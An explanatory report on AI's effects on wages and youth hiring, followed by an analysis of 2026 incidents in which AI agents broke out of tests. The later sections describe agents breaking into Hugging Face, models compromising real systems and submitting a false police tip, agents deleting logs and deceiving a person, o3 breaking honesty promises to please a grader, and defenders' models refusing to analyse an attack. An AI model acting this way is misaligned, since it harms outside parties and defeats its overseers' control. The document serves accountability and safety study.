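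In this model, automation displaces workers by moving tasks from people to machines. It also makes production cheaper, so customers can buy more, which increases demand for people in the tasks they still do. Meanwhile, companies invent new tasks at which people are better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this last effect reinstatement, because it brings labour back into production. Wages depend on the balance:

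average wage = labour's share of income × output per worker

Automation raises output per worker but lowers labour's share of income, so it can raise or lower the average wage. New tasks for people raise that share again.

New tasks have historically been a major source of jobs. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But the creation of new tasks has not always kept pace with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that from 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand for American labour by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks increased it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks increased it by only 0.35 percent. They inferred these figures from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers, which other things can also affect.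 If the estimates are roughly right, new tasks were already offsetting less of the effect of automation before AI chatbots were widely used.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and ten tasks, and customers always divide their spending equally among the tasks. Total income is $20,000 a day, so each task brings in $2,000. People do eight of the tasks and earn $16,000, or $160 each. Machines do the other two, and their owners get the remaining $4,000.

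AI then takes over three of the workers' tasks. Production becomes cheaper, and total income rises by a fifth, to $24,000. Each task now brings in $2,400, but people do only five of them, so the 100 workers share $12,000 and the average wage falls by a quarter, to $120.

Next, companies invent five new tasks. In earlier waves of technology, people did most of the new work because the existing machines could not. AI might be able to do it too.

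| | Tasks done by people | Total daily income | Labour's share | Average daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 of 10 | $20,000 | 80% | $160 |
| AI takes over three tasks | 5 of 10 | $24,000 | 50% | $120 |
| Five new tasks that only people can do | 10 of 15 | $26,400 | 67% | $176 |
| Five new tasks that AI does more cheaply | 5 of 15 | $30,000 | 33% | $100 |

If the new tasks require people, wages recover and end up higher than they started. This is the usual outcome, although the recovery in industrial Britain took longer than many workers' careers. If AI can do the new tasks more cheaply, the economy becomes even richer, but the average wage falls to $100. Income would have to reach $48,000, or 2.4 times its original level, before wages returned to $160.

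Earlier recoveries depended on new work that machines could not do, so history stops being a reliable guide at this point. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue that employment continued and wages rose in earlier waves of technology because people could learn nearly anything, while each machine did one kind of job. Zeytoon-Nejad argues, without data, that earlier machines also made people's thinking more valuable.

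AI can already do some of the new work it creates. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into supervising AI, but monitoring training runs was among the tasks that OpenAI's agents did best. People may keep other new tasks only because customers or the law require it.

Another, more general argument is that people will keep some work even if AI becomes better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time she could spend in court. Similarly, if computer chips are scarce, their owners will use them for the most valuable tasks and leave others to people. The argument is sound, but it shows only that people will have work, not that the work will pay well. Nobody will pay a person much more than it would cost to rent enough chips to do the same job, and that cost may keep falling.

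The example assumes that everyone keeps working however low the wage, but in practice many people would retire, study or claim benefits. It also treats workers as interchangeable, though an unemployed translator cannot quickly become a plumber. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) considers the overall effect on employment still uncertain, because AI can replace workers in some tasks and increase demand for labour by raising productivity. The model shows what would have to be true for the recovery to fail, but employment data are needed to tell whether it is failing.

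### Young workers since ChatGPT

The largest recent study finds no general collapse in employment, but a growing problem for young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divided them into five groups.

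Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as it did in the other groups. A year earlier, this gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

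Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent, so the 19 percent figure does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations but did not dismiss them more often. The pattern was almost the reverse among telephone operators, where older workers suffered most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined how people in different occupations used Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed whole tasks to Claude, and did not show the same decline where users mainly worked through tasks with its help. One possible reason is that junior staff rely more on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which a language model can learn, while senior staff rely on judgement gained from practice.

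We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but it is not proof. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, who might have had a difficult few years for other reasons. Before adjustments, young people's employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation had been to college reduced the difference to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and working from home as well reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

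That reduction is hard to interpret. If AI is especially good at what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of its real effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that a bad market for graduates is not the whole explanation. But in their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that some of the differences between occupations began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, which were the main results in earlier versions of the paper, have become more sensitive to the method used. The researchers call their findings early signs and make no causal claim.

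A French study, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found a similar pattern in different data, combining administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of how firms used AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5 percent in the least exposed. That amounted to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations, which include translation and journalism.

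But young people in those occupations were keeping their jobs for longer. The number of permanent contracts ending fell by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 6 percent in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so part of the fall in hiring may reflect caution among employees rather than employers' decisions to replace them. Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. This counts against large-scale displacement so far, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects, because firms that adopt AI early may have been growing faster anyway.

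This pattern does not appear in Canada. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study that used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. Researchers compared hiring and departures in the six months before ChatGPT's release with the most recent six months, and separated jobs in which AI would probably help workers from those in which it could replace them. For people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4 to 3.3 percent) than in jobs that AI could replace (from 3.2 to 3 percent).

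The hiring rate did drop from 2.5 to 1.9 percent in jobs that involve a lot of coding. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, told CityNews that people often mistake this for an effect of AI. The rate had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so companies may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. He also mentioned US tariffs and large changes in immigration, which make any effect of AI hard to isolate.

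| | Age | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 22–25 | Change in employment | −11% | +10% |
| France (Bergeaud and colleagues) | 21–29 | Change in permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Canada (CityNews) | 15–29 | Hiring rate, before and after | 3.2% to 3% | 4% to 3.3% |

The Canadian result is strong evidence against blaming AI for the whole decline in youth hiring, but it does not directly contradict the American one. The Canadian age group includes teenagers with weekend shop jobs, and including them could easily hide a change that mainly affects new graduates. The household survey also covers far fewer people in any one occupation than ADP's payroll records. Still, if AI had sharply reduced junior hiring throughout the Canadian economy, the survey should have shown some sign of it.

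A Swedish study better accounts for another explanation, that companies cut junior staff because they are in financial trouble. Magnus Lodefalk and his colleagues used records covering the entire workforce from 2019 to June 2025 to compare occupations within the same employer. Cutting all junior staff wouldn't by itself create a gap between an employer's exposed and less exposed jobs. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5 percent relative to other occupations. The researchers attributed the general decline in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy, and only part of the fall in youth employment to AI. Their estimate is much smaller than the American one, though it covers a year less and a different labour market.

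Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not also has problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that firms choose whether to adopt AI and may change their hiring in anticipation. A manager who expects AI to do a junior analyst's work next year may leave the post empty now. A comparison based on actual use would miss that lost job because it came before the firm used AI.

AI has therefore probably made it harder for some young people to enter exposed occupations, at least in the United States and Sweden, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. None of these studies shows that AI is displacing workers faster than earlier technologies did. No change in the payroll data is as abrupt as the move to automatic telephone switches, though AI affects many more occupations at once. In the American data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most, but not all, of the young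 workers' losses.

A lack of junior jobs could also do harm that takes years to appear. Companies need experienced staff, and people gain experience by doing junior work. Each company can save money by leaving the training to its competitors, but if they all do so, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire. The French firms in the survey by Genre and Parpais expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderate reduction in employment.

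### Labour's share of income

If automation is outpacing the creation of new tasks, workers' share of national income should fall even while most people still have jobs, and it has fallen in the United States. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The year 2026 is on track to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929.

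AI cannot have caused most of the decline, which began decades before ChatGPT. Economists have also blamed weaker trade unions, competition from imports and the growing power of large companies. The measure is also flawed because it counts none of self-employed people's income as pay.

AI may still have contributed to the latest fall in labour's share of national income without replacing anyone. If demand from data centres doubles a chipmaker's profits, labour's share falls even if every worker in the country keeps the same job at the same wage. In the task model, by contrast, labour's share falls because machines have taken over workers' tasks. Either process could produce a record low for the whole economy. To tell them apart, economists would have to check whether, among industries that use AI rather than sell it, labour's share is falling fastest where AI has taken over the most tasks.

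## When an AI agent acts against instructions, is that an ordinary accident?

In 2026, AI agents at several companies did things that nobody had asked for, including some that their developers had tried to prevent. Under the technology-generic framing, an agent that escapes from a test is like a boiler that bursts because somebody built it badly or ran it carelessly. Under the AI-specific framing, the cause may also be that training gave the agent an aim its developers did not intend.

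### Why complicated systems fail

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve there had stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling.

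Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand in time. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can interrupt them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom disrupts another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station has both properties, and extra safety devices can make it more complex. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the design of the whole system, although they may be rare.

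The engineer Nancy Leveson is more hopeful. Her version of system safety engineering treats safety as a problem of control. Managers set limits for engineers, engineers set limits for machines, and each level needs accurate information about the one below. An accident happens when somebody fails to enforce a limit or acts on a wrong understanding of the situation, even if no part breaks. The Mars Polar Lander's legs and software both worked as designed in 1999, but the lander probably crashed because the software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines.

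*Engineering a Safer World*, an online essay that shares its title with Leveson's book, applies her approach to AI. On this view, people lose control of a system gradually, and investigators should "think up the chain", from the machine to the organisation that runs it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Hundreds of agents got out of the closed test environment and broke into the hosting company Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* counts roughly 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Most attempts failed, but the agents gained administrative access to internal systems, read some source code and opened five customer datasets that were apparently related to tests of this kind. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public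 models and software.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion that same week, largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The leading models its defenders first tried unexpectedly refused to analyse the attack because of safeguards against hacking, so the defenders switched to another model, GLM, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that a model often cannot distinguish an honest request from a criminal one, and here that limitation hindered the victim's defence.

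Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it and went to the FBI. OpenAI then said that the agents were its own, after a delay of ten days according to Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping*. OpenAI had missed earlier signs for much longer. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) dates the first messages between agents to May and says that people at OpenAI remained mostly unaware of the scale of what followed. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked on the repairs together. OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published another with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

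### Anthropic's tests and a false murder tip

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which some of its models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. One model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company, then stopped after recognising that the target was real. At the time, Anthropic blamed its testing infrastructure and procedures more than the models' alignment, the German news agency dpa (2026) reported.

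Anthropic then searched more of its records and found milder cases, which it described on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that required payment or permission, and worked around the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. The company did not disclose how many incidents it found or how many records it searched, as Rijo points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge how common such behaviour is.

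On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a sensitive form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as though it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the submission was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, and replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies, began changing its training and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

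### Negligence, normal accident or learned aim?

Many security specialists blamed the people in charge. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. She says that attributing intent to the models is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn investigators that they may build the company's defence for it if they focus on the models' behaviour instead of management's decisions.

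FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses Perrow's theory and compares the attack with the Morris worm. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that he intended only to measure the network's size. Because of a bug, it disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. This led to the first computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers. An international network of such teams took until about 2005 to develop. FAI wants people to build something similar for AI agents much faster.

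The worm is a good precedent for responding to the attack on Hugging Face, but Perrow's theory fits the attack's cause less well. He reserved "normal" for accidents that even excellent management could not prevent. If Khlaaf is right about the basic precautions, the attack was a preventable accident of the kind that Leveson studies. Perrow also thought that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies, whereas FAI would accept occasional accidents and learn from them.

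The rival explanation is that the attack resulted from how the model was trained. The blog Astral Codex Ten called it a perfect example of an AI "pursuing task-success-based goals in unintended ways". According to Patel, OpenAI had been training a model to keep trying at problems that seem impossible, such as mathematical conjectures unresolved for decades. Some of its training tasks really were impossible, because they required internet access that OpenAI had forgotten to provide. The model had learned to persist, so it looked for a way to get that access.

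Patel also described the agents as three "secret AI civilizations", which the neuroscientist Anil Seth called "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed with Seth. The objection to the language is fair, but it doesn't affect the point about persistence. OpenAI had chosen to reward persistence, so the model's learned aim was partly a result of management's decisions. That may matter even if the company is responsible either way, just as a court that holds a man responsible for his dog's bite may still want to know whether he trained it to attack.

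The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan uses a dog to make a different distinction, between chatbots and agents. In an October interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) summarises his view that chatbots are like a dog that can bark but cannot bite, and that this is not true of agents. Kaplan says that AI has risks "like any powerful technology", and his worries include cybersecurity and product liability. He dismisses as nonsense the fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. None of the incidents supports that story. But an agent can have a learned aim without consciousness or a grievance if its training makes it keep working towards the same result when circumstances change.

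In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle position. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they do not think 30-year-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents, so they want research on better controls, tools that make existing controls easy to use, and changes in how companies are run. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, and they think companies should be liable for what their agents do.

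The two authors also admit that their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. These concessions are substantial because the original argument relied on companies having good business reasons to control their systems.

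Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents also support their claim that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do serious harm. The agents hid their actions poorly, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small losses. This is encouraging, but the evidence leaves out any agents that hid successfully. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to delete records of their actions. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that models under test had deceived a real person to get approval for something they were not supposed to do. The institute had never seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person, though it found no evidence of harm.

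### Changing what a model believes

One way to tell whether an agent's situation or its aim caused bad behaviour is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. If a model attacks a real company because it believes it is in a simulation, it has the kind of mistaken picture that Leveson describes, and correcting that picture should stop the attack. In a September reassessment of one of its July incidents, Anthropic edited the record of the incident to indicate more clearly that the target was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, recognised that real harm had become more likely but attacked anyway. Anthropic then called the behaviour misaligned, so its July explanation had been incomplete. The company added that the models had never strayed from the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had not concealed anything.

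*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on this question. In much of modern training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scores well. The model may learn to do either what its developers want or what the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

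To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, invented a disagreement. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of fictional memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to either keep a promise of honesty to its supervisor or break it to finish the work. The researchers could then calculate how strongly the model sided with the grader:

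grader's influence = promises broken when the grader rewards finishing − promises broken when the grader rewards honesty

A model that follows its developers should get a negative score, because the second copy has learned that the leadership wants the task finished. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run, about 300 times in each condition.

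| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Grader's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. It became honest after reading that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it read in the same documents that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task.

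The result might have been specific to promises, so the researchers also tested choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly chose the grader's preference as training went on. When the documents described a conflict only between users and OpenAI's leadership, its choices changed comparatively little, which makes it unlikely that the model had just become more suggestible. The researchers also trained three other models to please graders, users or the leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each had been trained to please.

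These versions of o3 had no safety training, and OpenAI did not release them. The tests covered only coding, where training rewards are especially strong. The experiment also cannot establish that the agents at Hugging Face were trying to please a grader, since a model trying only to finish its assigned task would have looked for the same answers. But the experiment does show that ordinary training can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it believes will earn a reward.

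### Repairing known faults

Engineers may still be able to correct a learned aim. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. These faults already had public tests. The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve several test scores at once without making the model much less capable.

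The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, proposed less effective methods. They had only one attempt, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could have achieved by trial and error. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help. The improvement in the models is still good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that alignment failures can be engineering problems.

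The repair depends on a test that detects the fault, and Højmark's result gives reason to doubt such tests. A model that has learned to please graders will do well on a safety test if it can work out what the test rewards, and training it against the test may teach it to recognise more tests. Chen and colleagues used an unseen test and longer conversations, which makes this less likely for their small models but does not rule it out for a much more capable one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related worry about research that nobody can easily check. Even if the AIs doing the research are not sabotaging it, their work may contain systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and a company may wrongly conclude that its next model is safe.

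### Where accident theory needs a concept of goals

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is the easiest incident to explain without the AI-specific framing. Claude had been told to carry out tasks on random web pages, and a random page may well contain a form that reaches real people. Simple programs have filled in web forms with rubbish for decades, which is why websites have spam filters. Leveson's approach also accounts for the test environment mistakenly connected to the internet, the weeks in which OpenAI did not notice its agents' messages, and the 81 days before the Philadelphia police heard about the tip. In each case, people had failed to set a limit or lacked information about what their system was doing.

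Accident theory alone is less helpful for understanding what the agents did after they met an obstacle. The Morris worm could spread only by the methods its author had written into it, so administrators could stop it by closing those holes. OpenAI's agents failed at most of what they tried, but they kept trying other ways to reach the same answers. Predicting an agent's next attempt therefore requires considering what result it is working towards. The same is true of Mythos 5, which continued after the evidence for a simulation had weakened, and of the late version of o3, whose honesty changed with its beliefs about the grader.

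Engineers can keep their existing methods and still account for this. Safety specialists already plan for workers who take shortcuts to meet a deadline, and security specialists plan for burglars who try the window when the door is locked. Engineers can likewise treat an AI agent as a part of the system with its own aim, and check whether its developers intended that aim.

The agents in these incidents had narrow aims. They were trying to finish a test or an assigned task, and there is no good evidence that they were pursuing a longer-term plan of their own. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) counts the Hugging Face attack as an early case of AI going rogue, but notes that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI. They ran on the company's own computers throughout the attack, and its staff could have switched them off.

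## How do benefit-focused and catastrophe-focused accounts differ on AI's harms?

What AI may do later partly determines how worrying the attack on Hugging Face is. In a benefit-focused account, the main danger is losing or delaying AI's potential benefits, so the attack is a problem to fix while pursuing them. In a catastrophe-focused account, the main danger is mass death, permanent loss of human control or a comparable disaster, and the attack is an early sign of it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a third position, in which AI transforms the economy over decades while people stay in control.

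### Three accounts of what AI could give

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. Shin (2023) quotes his claim that AI may be the "most important—and best—thing our civilization has ever created". He imagined a patient tutor for every child and a tireless assistant for every doctor and scientist. According to NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, he considered AI at least as important as electricity and microchips, and developing it a moral obligation.

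Andreessen then answered five fears: that AI would kill everyone, ruin society with hateful or false material, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse, and help criminals. He dismissed the first on the grounds that AI is mathematics and code, without the survival instinct that animals evolved, and he thought it no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He blamed the fear about jobs on the old mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work. He accepted that criminals would use AI, but thought that existing laws and AI-assisted defences could deal with them. His own greatest fear was that China would take the lead in AI.

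The toaster argument works better against the AI villains in films than against Stuart Russell's coffee robot, which would resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. OpenAI's agents also did not need a survival instinct to break into Hugging Face.

In September 2025, ITIF published a much more restrained defence of AI. It doubts that AI will match the effect of electricity, which gave people lighting, refrigerators, television and eventually computers. It calls even matching the internet's effect between 1995 and 2020 "a very high bar". ITIF says that AI's core ideas are decades old and that recent systems work so well because they have more data, faster chips and cheaper storage. It also argues that people still have to oversee AI in nearly every complex field, including scientific research. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which weakens the claim about research.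 The claim still partly holds, because OpenAI's agents needed human help with much of their longer research.

The most detailed hopeful account is *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei (2024), the chief executive of Anthropic. He suggested that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. He thought it could help cure most diseases, treat mental illness, speed up growth in poor countries and strengthen democracy. He presented the medical gains as a faster version of past progress. Life expectancy nearly doubled during the twentieth century, so he described another doubling as a continuation of the trend. He also listed processes that intelligence cannot speed up, such as clinical trials and the growth of cells in an experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor describe similar limits, but they expect them to delay the gains by decades, while Amodei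 expected a delay of years.

### Two accounts of catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Developers grow an AI system by training it, so they do not choose what it ends up wanting.
2. A superintelligence with even slightly wrong aims would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live.
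3. People would lose a conflict with it, even if nobody can predict how.

For the first step, they compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet their descendants invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. For the third, they use the example of a chess beginner who can predict that they will lose to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves.

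The comparison with evolution makes it plausible that training will produce unintended aims. It is weaker evidence about whether developers can correct them, because nothing in evolution corresponds to developers examining the results and trying to repair them. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues examined ten faults in small models and tried to repair them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that repairs to weak systems prove little, because the method has to work the first time on a system strong enough to resist further repairs. This is their main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect to see dangerous behaviour while it is still small enough to fix.

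*AI 2027* tells one possible version of the disaster month by month. It draws on trends in computing power and about 25 war games, in which participants acted out what companies and governments might do. It likens AI development to an arms race, in which an American company discovers that its best system may be deceiving it while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 its AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company pauses, replaces the system with ones whose reasoning people can read, and survives, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

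Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost any attempt to build superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone, whether or not there is a race. In *AI 2027*, catastrophe follows from a bad decision that a few people make under pressure, and a better decision leads to a different future. A reader can therefore find that scenario believable and still reject Yudkowsky and Soares's much stronger conclusion.

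### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei holds both a benefit-focused and a catastrophe-focused account. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks the reader to imagine that a new country suddenly appears with 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions for every one that anyone else takes. He then asks what a national security adviser should fear.

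The country might have hostile aims of its own. It might sell its services to terrorists or help a dictator seize power. Even if it only traded peacefully, it might put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change might destabilise societies in unforeseen ways. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei gave prominence to massive job losses. Most of his list consists of familiar causes of harm, such as terrorists, dictators and unemployment, with far larger effects. Only the first danger, hostile aims, requires AI to have acquired aims that nobody intended.

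He rejects two confident positions on that danger. The first is that AI models will do as they are told because, like a robot vacuum cleaner, they have no source of murderous impulses. He answers that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests. The second is that training will inevitably teach AI systems to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He calls this a "vague conceptual argument" with hidden assumptions, above all that a model consistently pursues one narrow goal. He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these.

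He still thinks some models could become dangerous for stranger reasons. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game. He doesn't think disaster is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, and he thinks people have good odds of avoiding it if they act carefully.

Amodei's objection to certainty is persuasive, but some of the evidence doesn't support his picture of mixed personalities. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied changed how honest it was to suit whatever the grader rewarded, so ordinary training had produced one fairly consistent aim. That aim was to score well in coding tasks, a much more limited aim than seizing power. Amodei also writes that people who don't build AI systems are badly calibrated about such arguments, yet some people who do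 build them are more worried than he sounds. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

The image of a country makes the scale easy to grasp, but it suggests a government with a common purpose. Fifty million copies of a model might coordinate better than any nation, or they might be working on unrelated tasks for different customers. Amodei admits the analogy is imperfect because the geniuses' motives could range from obedient to alien.

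### Ordinary harms with extraordinary gains

Critics say benefit-focused writing is inconsistent because it treats AI as revolutionary when it cures diseases and as just another tool when it does harm. The criticism applies to Andreessen, but not to everyone who is hopeful about AI.

| | Gains | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | As large as electricity's, or larger | Crime, and fears that accompany every new technology |
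| ITIF | Probably smaller than electricity's | Manageable in familiar ways |
| Amodei | A century of progress in five to ten years | Possibly the gravest security threat in a century |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Enormous, if anyone knew how to build it safely | Human extinction |

ITIF calls both the gains and the harms of AI ordinary, while Amodei calls both extraordinary. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that a superintelligence with good aims could do immense good, but they argue that nobody knows how to make one.

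Andreessen's combination of unprecedented gains and familiar harms is not necessarily contradictory, because the features that make a technology useful can differ from those that make it dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins, which no earlier method could have done, but it does not pursue goals or act on its own. If most of AI's gains came from such systems, the gains could be unprecedented while the harms stayed familiar.

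The defence fails when the same ability produces both the benefit and the harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to search for new drugs, reported changing their software to favour toxic molecules instead of rejecting them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Making any of them would still have required ingredients and a laboratory, so ordinary controls remained useful. But the same ability that made the software good at finding medicines had made it better at finding poisons. The tutors and assistants that Andreessen hopes for would need broad knowledge and the ability to act for people, which would also help someone planning a crime.

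ITIF points out another weakness in this combination, perhaps unintentionally. It concedes that if AI were unlike any earlier technology, the fact that societies coped with the earlier ones would be "much less reassuring". Andreessen relies on that history to dismiss the fear of mass unemployment, yet he also thinks AI may have a greater effect than electricity. He can infer less from earlier technologies the more he expects AI's effect to exceed theirs.

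### What nuclear weapons can and cannot show

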